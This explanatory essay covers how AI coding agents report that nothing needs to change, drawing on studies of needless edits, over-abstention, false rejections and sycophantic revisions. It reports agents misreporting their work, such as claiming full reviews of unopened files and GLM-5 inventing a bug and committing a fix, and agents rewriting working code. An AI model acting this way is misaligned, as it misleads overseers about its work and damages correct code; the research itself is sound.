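# How AI agents should certify that nothing needs to change

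## What an agent claims when it says nothing needs to change

A no-change claim is an AI agent's report that something is already correct and should be left as it is. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can read files, run commands and edit what it finds. When people give an agent a task, such as fixing a fault, reviewing a patch or watching a server, they usually assume that something is wrong. Often nothing is, and the agent has to report that. Whoever receives the report must then decide whether to close the ticket, merge the code or stop looking. A no-change certificate is a no-change claim with evidence that somebody else can check.

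According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the Copilot assistant does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub and leaves no comment in 29 percent of its reviews.

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer reports in March that an online shop's invoicing program prints totals a few cents too high on discounted orders. In April a developer reworks the rounding code for another reason and probably fixes the bug without knowing it. Nobody closes the report, and in June the shop asks a coding agent to resolve it. The agent looks around and answers that no change is needed.

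Real projects are full of stale bug reports like this one. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49 percent of all bug reports. In the paper's 200 test tasks, the repair was already in place, but agents edited the working code anyway in 35 to 65 percent of cases. In one run that ETH Zurich put online, the model GPT-5.4 mini received a stale report about the web framework Django. It edited the code that connects to the PostgreSQL database, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and submitted the edit. "No change needed" is therefore often the right answer, but it is hard to work out what that answer means.

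### Five readings of the same answer

The agent's answer about the invoices could stand for any of these statements:

- (a) I found no problem.
- (b) I looked in a way that would probably have found a problem if there were one.
- (c) Any difference that remains is smaller than a stated margin, say two cents.
- (d) The program meets its specification, and here is a test or proof that you can check.
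- (e) Leaving the program alone is better than any change on offer.

Readings (a) and (b) describe the agent's search, (c) and (d) describe the program, and (e) compares courses of action. Each can be true while the next is false, so they do not form one scale of confidence.

Suppose the agent read the rounding code and saw nothing wrong. Then "I found no problem" is true. But the agent never printed an invoice for a discounted order, so its search had little chance of exposing the fault, and (b) is false. The agent has only a non-detection, meaning that a check ran and reported no problem.

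An agent can accurately say "I found no problem" about a file it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model. Agents still left files unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

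Now suppose the agent prints invoices for five hundred discounted orders from last month and recomputes every total independently, and they all match. That check would very probably have caught the fault in the report, so (b) is true. But the shop also accepts gift cards, and the total is three euros off when a customer combines one with a discount. The check missed this error because nobody did that last month. The remaining difference is far larger than two cents, so (c) is false.

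Or suppose the agent can show that no total is ever off by more than one cent. A margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the shop has to declare it before anyone runs the test. If the margin is two cents, (c) holds. But if the tax rules require totals that are exact to the cent, the program still violates its specification, and (d) is false.

The step from (d) to (e) can also fail. The totals may be exact, with a test suite to show it, while each invoice takes forty seconds to print. If a colleague has a tested one-line change that cuts this to one second, and the specification has no speed requirement, the program is correct but still worth changing.

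Reading (e) does not require the program to be correct. If a handful of totals are one cent off, the shop will retire the program at the end of the month, and the only available patch rewrites the whole tax module, then leaving the program alone is the better choice even though the program is wrong. Mozilla's *Bug Statuses*, the guide to closing reports about Firefox and its other software, uses the label WONTFIX for a real bug that nobody will ever fix. An agent that has grounds for (e) but reports (d) does some harm, because the next person to copy the rounding code will copy the error too.

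Other labels in the same guide are less precise. WORKSFORME applies when every attempt to reproduce a bug failed and reading the code gave no clue, but also when the bug did exist, has gone away, and "so was probably fixed in another bug". jruderman complained in *"A Bug's Life Cycle" is misleading about WORKSFORME vs FIXED* that developers used the label in both ways while the documentation gave only the first. In the argument that followed, one developer objected that the label implied that reporters of real bugs had described them badly. Another wanted to keep vanished bugs separate from repaired ones, so as to know which to revisit. After about four years, Mozilla closed the thread by writing both meanings into the definition.

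AI products also blur these readings. CodeRabbit (2026), which sells automated code review, says on a help page that its message about having no actionable comments confirms that the review finished, that it detected no bugs or risks, and that "No further action is required before merging". A review that detected nothing supports (a), but the claim that no further action is required is closer to (d) or (e), and the message includes no evidence for either.

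### Untouched code with other causes

An agent may also leave the invoice program alone because it refused the job, lacked the means to do it, ran out of time or could not tell whether a change was needed. The code looks the same afterwards in every case.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on eight situations in which they should hold back: a missing parameter, an ambiguous request, conflicting constraints, high stakes, insufficient tools, a tool that fails, conflicting evidence, and a risk that emerges midway. The list does not include work that is already done. An agent gets credit for holding back only if it explicitly refuses or asks a question, so silently stopping partway does not count.

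*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the reasons for pausing into missing information, a state the agent cannot confirm, and missing authority. With the invoices, the report might not identify the currency, the test database might be down, or the agent might not have permission to change billing code. These are all good reasons to stop, but none of them is evidence of whether the totals are correct.

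Running out of time is the easiest to mistake for a verdict. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) also gave agents bugs that he had already repaired. He recorded a "clean abstain" when the agent deliberately submitted an empty patch and a "no submit" when it used up its steps without deciding. The distinction matters because an agent can also leave a live bug untouched. When he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one in the plotting library matplotlib, it spent all 250 steps of all five runs repeating the same search commands and never edited a line. Taking the untouched code as a sign that nothing needed fixing would have been wrong in every run. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, likewise separates missing claims from incorrect ones, since a budget limit can end an attempt before the agent gives any judgment.

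"I do not know" deserves its own label, and some institutions give it one. Mozilla's INCOMPLETE label covers, among other things, reports with too little information to tell whether the bug is still present. Nuclear inspectors make finer distinctions. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it concluded this only about the material those states had declared. For 2025, according to an EU statement to the agency's board, the inspectors could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

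### Correct by which specification, and as of when

A specification defines the conditions the state is supposed to satisfy, and "correct" has no meaning without one. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A program that is correct under one reading is wrong under the other, and only the user can settle which reading applies.

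A proof has the same limit. It covers all possible inputs, while tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, but both check the program against the specification somebody wrote. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An agent could attach a valid, machine-checked proof to that useless program and claim (d) in good faith. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) makes the general point that a program can pass verification and still be wrong if the formal specification admits outputs that the informal description rules out.

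Whether a reviewer is right to accept a patch can depend on which document counts as the specification. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches to Django. They had labelled 55 of the patches wrong, mostly because those patches failed strict tests derived from the official fix. For 32 of the 55, the original issue may not require what the failing test checks. Accepting one of those 32 is a mistake if the test is the specification, but perhaps not if the issue is.

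Whether a no-change claim is true also depends on the date. If the tax authority switches on 1 July from rounding each line of an invoice to rounding only the total, a claim that was true in June is false in July, even though the program is the same. Specifications also go out of date when the code changes and they are not updated. In the experiments of *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Codex CLI rewrote existing, working code in 20 of 80 runs to match an outdated instruction file. Those edits were repairs according to the instruction file, but when the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

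Both the claim and its evidence need a date. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the work reports they sampled. They say that evidence must match a claim's object, conditions and state. A test that passed on April's version of the invoice program is weak support for a claim about June's version if anybody merged a change in May.

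### The two errors, and two numbers that bear on them

With a specification and a date fixed, the agent can go wrong in two directions.

| | Agent reports that nothing needs to change | Agent edits the program |
|---|---|---|
| **The fault is still there** | Missed problem | Repair, if the edit works |
| **The program is already correct** | Correct no-change claim | Needless change |

An agent misses a problem when it passes something that is wrong, and makes a needless change when it edits something that was already correct. A reviewer that only gives verdicts cannot make edits, but it can judge correct work to be wrong. This is a false rejection, and it often leads someone else to make the needless change. Shen and colleagues call a missed problem a "false success" and a false rejection a "false alarm", and Mehta calls a needless change a "false action". Action bias is a tendency to make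 needless changes, and over-abstention is a tendency to leave alone things that need repair.

People made both errors long before there were agents. Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, examined 188,319 reports from six projects and found that developers had closed 17 percent as non-reproducible at least once. Only 3 percent of those were later marked as fixed. When the researchers inspected 120 of the reports marked as fixed, about two thirds were real faults that somebody had eventually reproduced and patched. They also describe a Facebook security hole that let anyone post on other users' walls. Facebook's engineers had set the report aside because it lacked the detail they needed to reproduce the problem.

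A check's detection probability is the chance that it reports a problem when there is one. It depends on both the check and the kind of fault. Printing invoices for full-price orders has zero probability of detecting a fault that affects only discounts, however many invoices the agent prints. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, no combination of model and effort setting rejected more than 55 percent of the wrong patches. Nearly all of those patches had been chosen because they passed the benchmark's ordinary tests but failed stricter ones, so cruder faults would presumably be easier to catch.

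The other number is the base rate, the share of cases that have a problem before anyone checks. It depends on where the cases come from. Of the non-reproducible reports that Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues classified, 45 percent described faults that other changes had already removed, but that figure may not apply to reports that nobody has yet tried to reproduce. The base rate in a test set can also be misleading. Shen and colleagues deliberately included many wrong patches in theirs, 55 out of 90, but they put the base rate at 16.7 percent among Django patches that pass the ordinary tests.

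Detection probability and base rate both affect how much a clean result should reassure anyone, and a good figure for one can hide a bad figure for the other. At a base rate of 16.7 percent, a reviewer that approved every patch without reading it would be right about five times in six, even though its detection probability would be zero.

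## How AI agents treat work that is already correct

FixedBench, a benchmark that Gloaguen and colleagues released in May 2026, tests what agents do when they are given correct code and a bug report that suggests it is broken. It uses 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks built on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the developers' own repair and with tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. Agents normally receive the broken code, but for FixedBench the researchers applied the repair before giving the agent the old bug report. The right answer was an empty patch. Agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty, and only edits to the working code counted as needless changes.

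The five models, all current in early 2026, were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. They ran in four harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and run commands. Conditions were favourable because the project was ready to run and the latest entry in its version history was the repair. Even so, the best models made needless changes in about a third of cases.

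Making the repair easier or harder to see had only a moderate effect. When the researchers deleted the version history and left the agent to install the project, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 50 percent of cases, down from 65, and GPT-5.4 mini in 52.5 percent, down from 60.5. When they kept everything and added a passing test for the reported bug, the figures rose to 72.7 and 70 percent, which means both agents still edited the code in more than a quarter of cases.

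ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich laboratory behind the benchmark, also tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, the full GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 on a different mix of tasks, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer and less familiar projects. No model did significantly better than 50 percent, and most stayed below 30 percent. In the 135 newer tasks, the bug report named the version of the code in which the bug had appeared, so the agents could have checked what had changed since then to see whether the bug still needed fixing, but most never did. The models' ranking followed their scores on a test of whether a model pushes back against nonsensical requests, rather than their coding ability.

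### Four ways of asking

Gloaguen and colleagues gave two of the models the same 200 tasks under four different instructions. The table shows how often each model correctly left the repaired code alone. Most figures have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
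| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Surprisingly, the instruction in the third row, to reproduce the bug, made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Reproducing a bug means following the steps in the report to see whether the fault appears, which should reveal a stale report. The prompt's wording explains much of this result. The reproduction step is followed by "fix the issue and verify the reproduction now fails", with no instruction for when the bug does not appear, so an agent that follows the prompt literally has to find something to fix. The fourth instruction covers that case in one line.

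The records of what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run support this explanation. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, label the steps in each run. Under the third instruction, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 70 percent of runs, up from 42.5 percent with the bare report, and it acknowledged that the bug was already gone in 79.5 percent. But it left the code alone in only 65.5 percent. In at least 14 percent of runs, then, it acknowledged that there was nothing to fix and edited the code anyway. Under the fourth instruction it acknowledged the repair at almost the same rate, 81 percent, and left the code alone in 80.5 percent. The extra line hardly changed what the agent found out. It changed what the agent did afterwards. (The labels are approximate: against human labels on 50 runs, about four in five of the model's were right, and it missed a quarter of what the humans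 marked.)

Given only the bug report, Sonnet made a needless change in 70 of 200 runs, and in 87 percent of those it altered code unrelated to the report. ETH SRI describes a run in which GLM-5 discovered that an earlier commit had fixed the issue, then reported a nonexistent bug elsewhere in the program and committed a change for it without checking whether the change did anything. Runs that ended correctly differed early on, with the agent consulting the version history in 64 percent of them, compared with 31 percent of the runs with needless edits. The agent also added a test more often in the correct runs, in 69 percent compared with 41 percent, which suggests that writing a test can take the place of a needless edit when an agent is inclined to produce something.

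More reasoning effort barely helped GPT-5.4 mini. Raising it from low to extra high increased the rate of correct abstention from 61.5 to 65.8 percent. The main experiment also used extra high effort but got 60.5 percent, so two measurements at the same setting differ by more than that increase. This is what one would expect if agents fail more because they misunderstand the job than because they can't tell whether the bug exists. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this bias toward action comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change.

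So far, the fourth instruction seems to be an improvement with no downside. It did not reduce the share of tasks that either model solved in the ordinary version, where the bug is still present.

### Code that somebody half repaired

A third kind of starting point showed the drawback of the fourth instruction. The researchers had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the repairs, kept 150 attempts that failed the tests, and applied them to the code before giving the agent the bug report. The code had already been changed but was still wrong, so the agent should have repaired it. Under the fourth instruction, Sonnet 4.6 left it alone in 81.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6 percent.

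Most of this over-abstention occurred even without the instruction. With the bare bug report, the figures were already 70.7 and 77.3 percent, and the better prompt added about 11 points for one model and 16 for the other. More worryingly, with the bare report Sonnet left finished repairs alone in 65 percent of cases and botched repairs alone in 70.7 percent, so an empty patch from it was almost no evidence of whether the code worked. The two sets contain different tasks, and the botched ones are harder. Sonnet solved only 27 percent of them even when starting from the original broken code, and 9 percent with the botched repair in place.

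An instruction of this kind changes how readily an agent stops without improving its ability to tell a finished repair from an unfinished one. If that ability is poor, the agent will make fewer needless changes but miss more problems. The particular check in the prompt probably makes things worse, because a bad patch often handles the exact example in the bug report and fails on similar cases. An agent that runs the example sees it pass, which under the prompt means it should change nothing.

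A test that contains only correct work, or only broken work, can reward an agent for treating all work the same way. Liu and colleagues avoid this by pairing each task where the agent should act with a nearly identical one where it should hold back. They give credit only when the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of the 17 models they tested, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 did so in fewer than half. How well a model held back was largely independent of how well it did the tasks. The same scoring rule would suit tests that include work that is already correct.

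### Reviewers that reject correct programs

An agent that only reviews code might judge correct work more fairly, because it has no edit to make. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a University of Sydney study, tested this on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. Five models read the requirement and the program, without running anything, and judged whether the program met the requirement. The models were old by 2026 standards: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

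GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent of the correct programs in HumanEval, one of the three collections that supplied the tasks, when asked only for a yes or no. It rejected 58.5 percent when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2 percent when it had to explain and supply a fix. All five models rejected more correct HumanEval programs when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked only for a yes or no, although asking for just an explanation slightly lowered the rate for two of them.

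The longer prompts did help GPT-4o catch bugs. On MBPP, the largest collection, it accepted 19 buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none under the longer prompts, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. It rejected about 14 more correct programs for each additional bug it caught, in a test where half the programs were buggy. In a project where one program in ten is buggy, the same behaviour would reject nine times as many correct programs for each additional bug caught.

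Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In almost half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without naming any input on which the program would fail. Another 14 percent rested on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13 percent on a supposed boundary mistake, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal", and 12 percent on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation in 61 cases, and in 93 percent of those it rejected the program but gave an explanation that read like an approval.

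A request for an explanation can make a verdict worse. In these prompts, the model answers yes or no before justifying its answer, so the explanation comes too late to inform the decision. The longest prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, which may itself imply that something is wrong.

A newer experiment, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), separates these effects. It tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. For three models that normally answer briefly, putting the reasoning before the verdict, with no other change, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step did not help when the verdict still came first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. Under the original format, 15 answers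 gave a verdict followed by an explanation that reached the opposite conclusion. Explanations are therefore not harmful in themselves, but they have to come before the verdict to help.

Across Mahmud's 12 models, false rejections outnumbered missed problems by 325 to 59. The models misapplied rules of the language and invented requirements about timing or coding conventions. Error rates varied widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8 percent of the correct modules and missed 3.5 percent of the bugs, while GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9 percent of the correct modules and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 13.2 percent of the correct modules. The best recent models now rarely reject correct modules that are short and have a complete specification.

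Which way a reviewer errs depends as much on the code as on the model, so its record on one kind of code is a poor guide to which way it will err on another. The Claude reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues made the opposite error, accepting nearly half or more of the subtly wrong Django patches.

Jin and Chen also tried to reduce false rejections with a filter. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions. It overturns the rejection if the original passes the tests and the fix either makes no difference that the tests can detect or breaks something. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent on HumanEval and from 69 to 28.9 percent on MBPP, with a small rise in missed problems. The gain is partly an artefact, because the filter could use the benchmark's own tests, and a reviewer with tests that good would hardly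 need a model's opinion. Still, it is sensible to require a proposed fix with each objection, because a program can check the fix but usually can't check an objection made only in prose.

### Mistaken complaints and outdated instructions

An agent can be given a stale bug report when it starts, or a user can wrongly tell it that work it has finished and tested is incorrect. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, studied the second case at Google with five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one of the coding tests, a simulated user made mistaken complaints that named no failing case. Agents made needless changes after 56 to 80 percent of those complaints, depending on the model. The figure for 4.0 Argon, the newest model, was 58 percent.

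In a simpler test, agents only judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, before and after a complaint that gave no details. The complaint led them to wrongly reject 12.2 percent of the requirements they had correctly judged to be met. It contained little information about which part was broken, and it lowered the agents' confidence about as much on requirements the patch met as on those it didn't.

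Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down what it claims about its work, what it checked and how confident it is in each claim before it reads the user's reply. The agent then consults this list when deciding how to respond. If the complaint is vague and the claim is well supported, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it checks that case. In the patch judgments, false rejections fell from 12.2 percent to one case in more than six thousand. In the coding test, needless changes also fell, but they still followed between 23 and 50 percent of mistaken complaints.

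The timing of the record matters a great deal. In a test on finished reports and calculations, mistaken complaints led agents to spoil 54.7 percent of the correct drafts. That fell to 12 percent when the agents wrote a record before reading the complaint, but only to 45.3 percent when they wrote the same record afterwards, presumably because the complaint had already influenced what they wrote.

Telling the agent to stand firm works less well than the written record, for the same reason that the fourth instruction in FixedBench had a drawback. As Bui made the stand-firm instruction more insistent, agents resisted more of the mistaken hints but also rejected more of the valid ones. When the code was unfinished, agents given stand-firm rules left it unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports. With the written record, the agent attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports in that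 test. In the test on finished drafts, it repaired 23 of 25 flawed drafts with the record and 24 without it. The record can avoid the tradeoff because, unlike a general rule, it shows which parts the agent actually checked. The samples were small, the users were simulated, and all the models were Google's. Bui also found that writing the full record too early could cause smaller models to keep an unfinished draft.

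Agents cannot always check whether an accusation is true. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents on correct work that is blamed for a later failure elsewhere. The workspace contains the reasons for the work and its history, but the agents cannot get the facts that would settle the accusation. The right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. Across 14 recent models running in Claude Code, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60 percent of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the work, much as Sonnet 4.6 edited code after acknowledging that the bug was gone.

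An outdated instruction can have the same effect even when nobody complains. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* used 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and all the working code used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature, and nine in ten of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. It described the existing code as the part that didn't conform, though it never rewrote that code. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies and sometimes rewrote the existing code, removing a median of 198 lines when it did.

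The researchers say this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. An outdated sentence in the instruction file therefore also ranks above the code. The remedy was again a sentence, this time in the user's own settings, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and the rewrites stopped.

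That is a very large effect for one sentence, but in all 40 projects the file was outdated and the code was right. If a team has just adopted a new rule and has not yet converted its code, the same sentence would tell the agent to preserve the old practice. The experiment included no such projects, so it measured the benefit of the sentence but not the harm it could do. FixedBench looked equally one-sided until its researchers added the botched repairs.

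### Needless changes inside successful patches

Even when a task is necessary, agents can change working code that they didn't need to touch. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI with 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They split each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unnecessary. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 percent of the code blocks in an average patch were unnecessary.

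That number is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for people. The researchers at Microsoft put the developers' own patches through the same procedure and found about 14 percent. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, the figure was about 20 percent for both agents and developers. Agents' patches to SWE-bench Verified were more than twice as long as the developers', but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

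Whether agents do better than developers depends on the measure. A block can matter even though no test exercises it, so the researchers also used a stricter measure that counts a block as needed if undoing it changes the program in the same way as departing from the developers' patch. On this measure, agents did about 4.5 points worse than developers instead of 2 points better, but the measure favors developers because it is based on their patches. The safest reading is that agents working on a real bug leave roughly as much surplus code as people do. This is a much milder result than FixedBench's, and it suggests that action bias does most of its damage when agents have no real task to do.

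The surplus code can do harm. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed further, 89 percent changed the program's behaviour, for instance by suppressing an error on some nearby input. Agents wrote 83 percent of the surplus while writing the fix itself, and leftover debugging code almost never survived into the final patch. When the researchers asked the models to justify every block of their own patches and drop the rest, the models found only about a third of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of what they dropped was needed.

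### Google's filter for doubtful repairs

A company that runs such agents at scale can also put filters around them. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Google tried on its internal repair agent so that developers would see fewer useless patches. The first predicts from the bug report alone whether the agent is likely to succeed, and if not, the agent doesn't run. The second judges the finished patch. One model call uses the report and the original source files to describe what a correct fix should look like, and another compares the patch with that description. Adding the description reduced the share of wrong patches the judge accepted from 64 percent to 28 percent.

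The researchers tested this on 174 bugs reported by Google employees, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, as the repair agent. Without filters, patches passed the bug's hidden test 11 percent of the time. The first filter alone raised that to 21 percent, the second alone, in its strictest setting, raised it to 29 percent, and both together raised it to 53 percent. On 198 machine-reported crashes, where only the second filter applied, developers or the researchers judged 62 percent of the surviving patches correct, compared with 38 percent without the filter.

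The filters also caused a great deal of over-abstention. The strictest combination left only 12 of the 174 bugs. The agent could repair 47 of the 174 at least once in twenty attempts, but by the paper's figures only about 17 of those 47 got past the first filter. This may be a good trade-off for Google's purpose, since a developer loses time on every bad patch and can still fix the remaining bugs by hand.

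This system's abstentions, however, are not claims that no change is needed. Cambronero and colleagues assume that every bug requires a change to the code and that somebody has already established this. The first filter holds the agent back when the bug looks too hard or the report is too vague. The filter never sees the code, so it cannot detect that the bug is gone. Its guidelines favour reports with a clear problem, a precise location and steps to reproduce the fault, and a stale report can have all three. The agent would then work on the bug, and if the run rightly ended without a patch, the statistics would leave it out along with the runs that failed to produce one.

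## When finding no problem is evidence that there is none

An agent that leaves working code alone for a good reason has usually run some check and found nothing wrong. The step from that non-detection to a no-change claim relies on an argument that agents' reports seldom spell out:

1. If there were a problem, this check would probably have found it.
2. The check found no problem.
3. So there is probably no problem.

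Anybody can confirm the second premise from a log. The first is harder to establish, and "I found no problem" omits it. The agent that recomputed five hundred discounted invoices can defend the first premise, at least for the rounding fault in the report, unlike the agent that only read the code.

### Arguments from ignorance

Without the first premise, only the argument from ignorance remains, in which a claim is taken to be true because nobody has shown it to be false. Most logic handbooks call this a fallacy. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) illustrates the problem by using the same form of argument to reach opposite conclusions: God must exist, since nobody has proved otherwise, and God must not exist, since nobody has proved otherwise. A coding agent could make the same mistake with an untested module, concluding either that it should stay because nobody has shown it to be broken,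 or that it needs a rewrite because nobody has shown that it works.

The philosopher Douglas Walton takes a milder view in *Arguments from Ignorance*, accepting the argument in many practical settings but rejecting it in others, such as the Salem witchcraft trials. According to *Conceptualizing fallacies*, one of his tests is whether the arguer can add the premise that any evidence would have turned up. People can reasonably say that the pesticide quintozene is harmless to humans because nobody has shown otherwise, if scientists have run experiments that would have revealed the harm. In the McCarthy hearings, accusers treated people as communists because nothing in the files disproved it. Government files do not normally contain proof that somebody is not a communist, so the lack of such proof was not evidence against the accused.

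Walton also thinks it reasonable to treat a gun as loaded when nobody knows whether it is. No one has searched for anything in this case, and the argument rests on how bad a mistake would be. *Conceptualizing fallacies* objects that he switches between a test about evidence and a test about consequences, with no rule for choosing between them. The objection is fair, but separating belief from action explains the gun case, because someone can handle a gun carefully without believing that it is loaded. In the same way, an agent may leave a payment system alone because a bad edit would do serious harm. That reason supports reading (e), that leaving the system alone is the best option, but it doesn't support thinking that the system is correct.

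The first premise concerns the checker as much as the thing it checks. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing, wonders whether something is wrong with their nose, and sniffs a mandarin. The mandarin provides no information about the durians, but smelling it confirms that the nose works, so the shopper can now be confident that there are no durians around. Software testers do something similar when they plant a fault to see whether a check finds it.

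Mazor adds that people infer absence more confidently when they know exactly where the evidence would be. A missing J is obvious between I and K but easy to overlook in a jumble of letters. If the agent knows that the rounding fault would make one particular order come to 19.99 euros instead of 19.97, it can find out whether the fault is present by printing that order. If it looks through the code for "anything odd" without knowing what to expect, finding nothing is weaker evidence that the code is sound.

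### Complete lists

Some computer systems have the first premise built in. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) calls this the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats anything it cannot derive from its data as false. Reiter's example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user may conclude that the flight does not connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry would leave the question undecided.

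Reiter also gives a small table showing which of four teachers teach which students, and asks who does not teach student B. Two of the teachers are never listed with B, but ordinary logic doesn't let us conclude that they don't teach B, because the table records only who teaches whom. Storing all the negative facts would be impractical, since they usually far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption makes this unnecessary, but only if "There are no gaps in our knowledge". If the school is unsure whether a certain teacher teaches a certain student, it can't treat the missing entry as a no.

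The assumption is therefore justified when somebody keeps the list complete. An airline has a strong reason to, since it cannot sell seats on a flight that isn't in its system. Version control software is designed to record every committed change, so if an agent searches the whole history and finds no commit to the rounding code since April, there was none. Users put up with many faults without reporting them, so a list of open bug reports has no comparable guarantee of being complete, and an empty one is a poor reason to call the program correct.

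According to Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, a sound argument from ignorance requires a closed body of knowledge and an exhaustive search of it. Agents left files unopened in two thirds of the reviews by Smyth and colleagues, so those reviews failed the second condition, however complete the files were.

Even with a complete search, the closed-world assumption can contradict what is already known. Suppose a database records that the fault lies in either the rounding code or the tax table, but not which. The system can derive neither possibility, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the recorded fact. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database that has no such either-or facts. Agents can make the same mistake when they clear files one at a time. If the shop has a printed invoice from this morning with a wrong total, and the agent has found no fault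 in any file, the agent should conclude that its check of the files has a low detection probability.

### How far a clean result moves the odds

Most checks fall well short of a complete search of a complete list, so the first premise holds only to a degree. Suppose the fault is still present in 30 percent of tickets like the invoice one, and the check detects 60 percent of these faults but wrongly flags 10 percent of correct programs.

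Out of 1,000 such tickets, 300 have a live fault, and the check passes 120 of those. It also passes 630 of the 700 correct programs. So 120 of the 750 clean results are for faulty programs, which leaves a 16 percent chance of a problem after a clean result. If the check detects 95 percent of faults, it passes only 15 faulty programs along with the same 630 correct ones, and the chance of a problem falls to 2.3 percent.

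The general rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if there is a problem, divided by how probable it is if there is none. For a clean result the ratio is

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

where d is the detection probability and f is the rate of false rejections. Multiplying the odds of a problem before the check by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In the example, the odds start at 3 to 7. The weaker check has a ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the stronger one a ratio of 0.05/0.9, or 0.056. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

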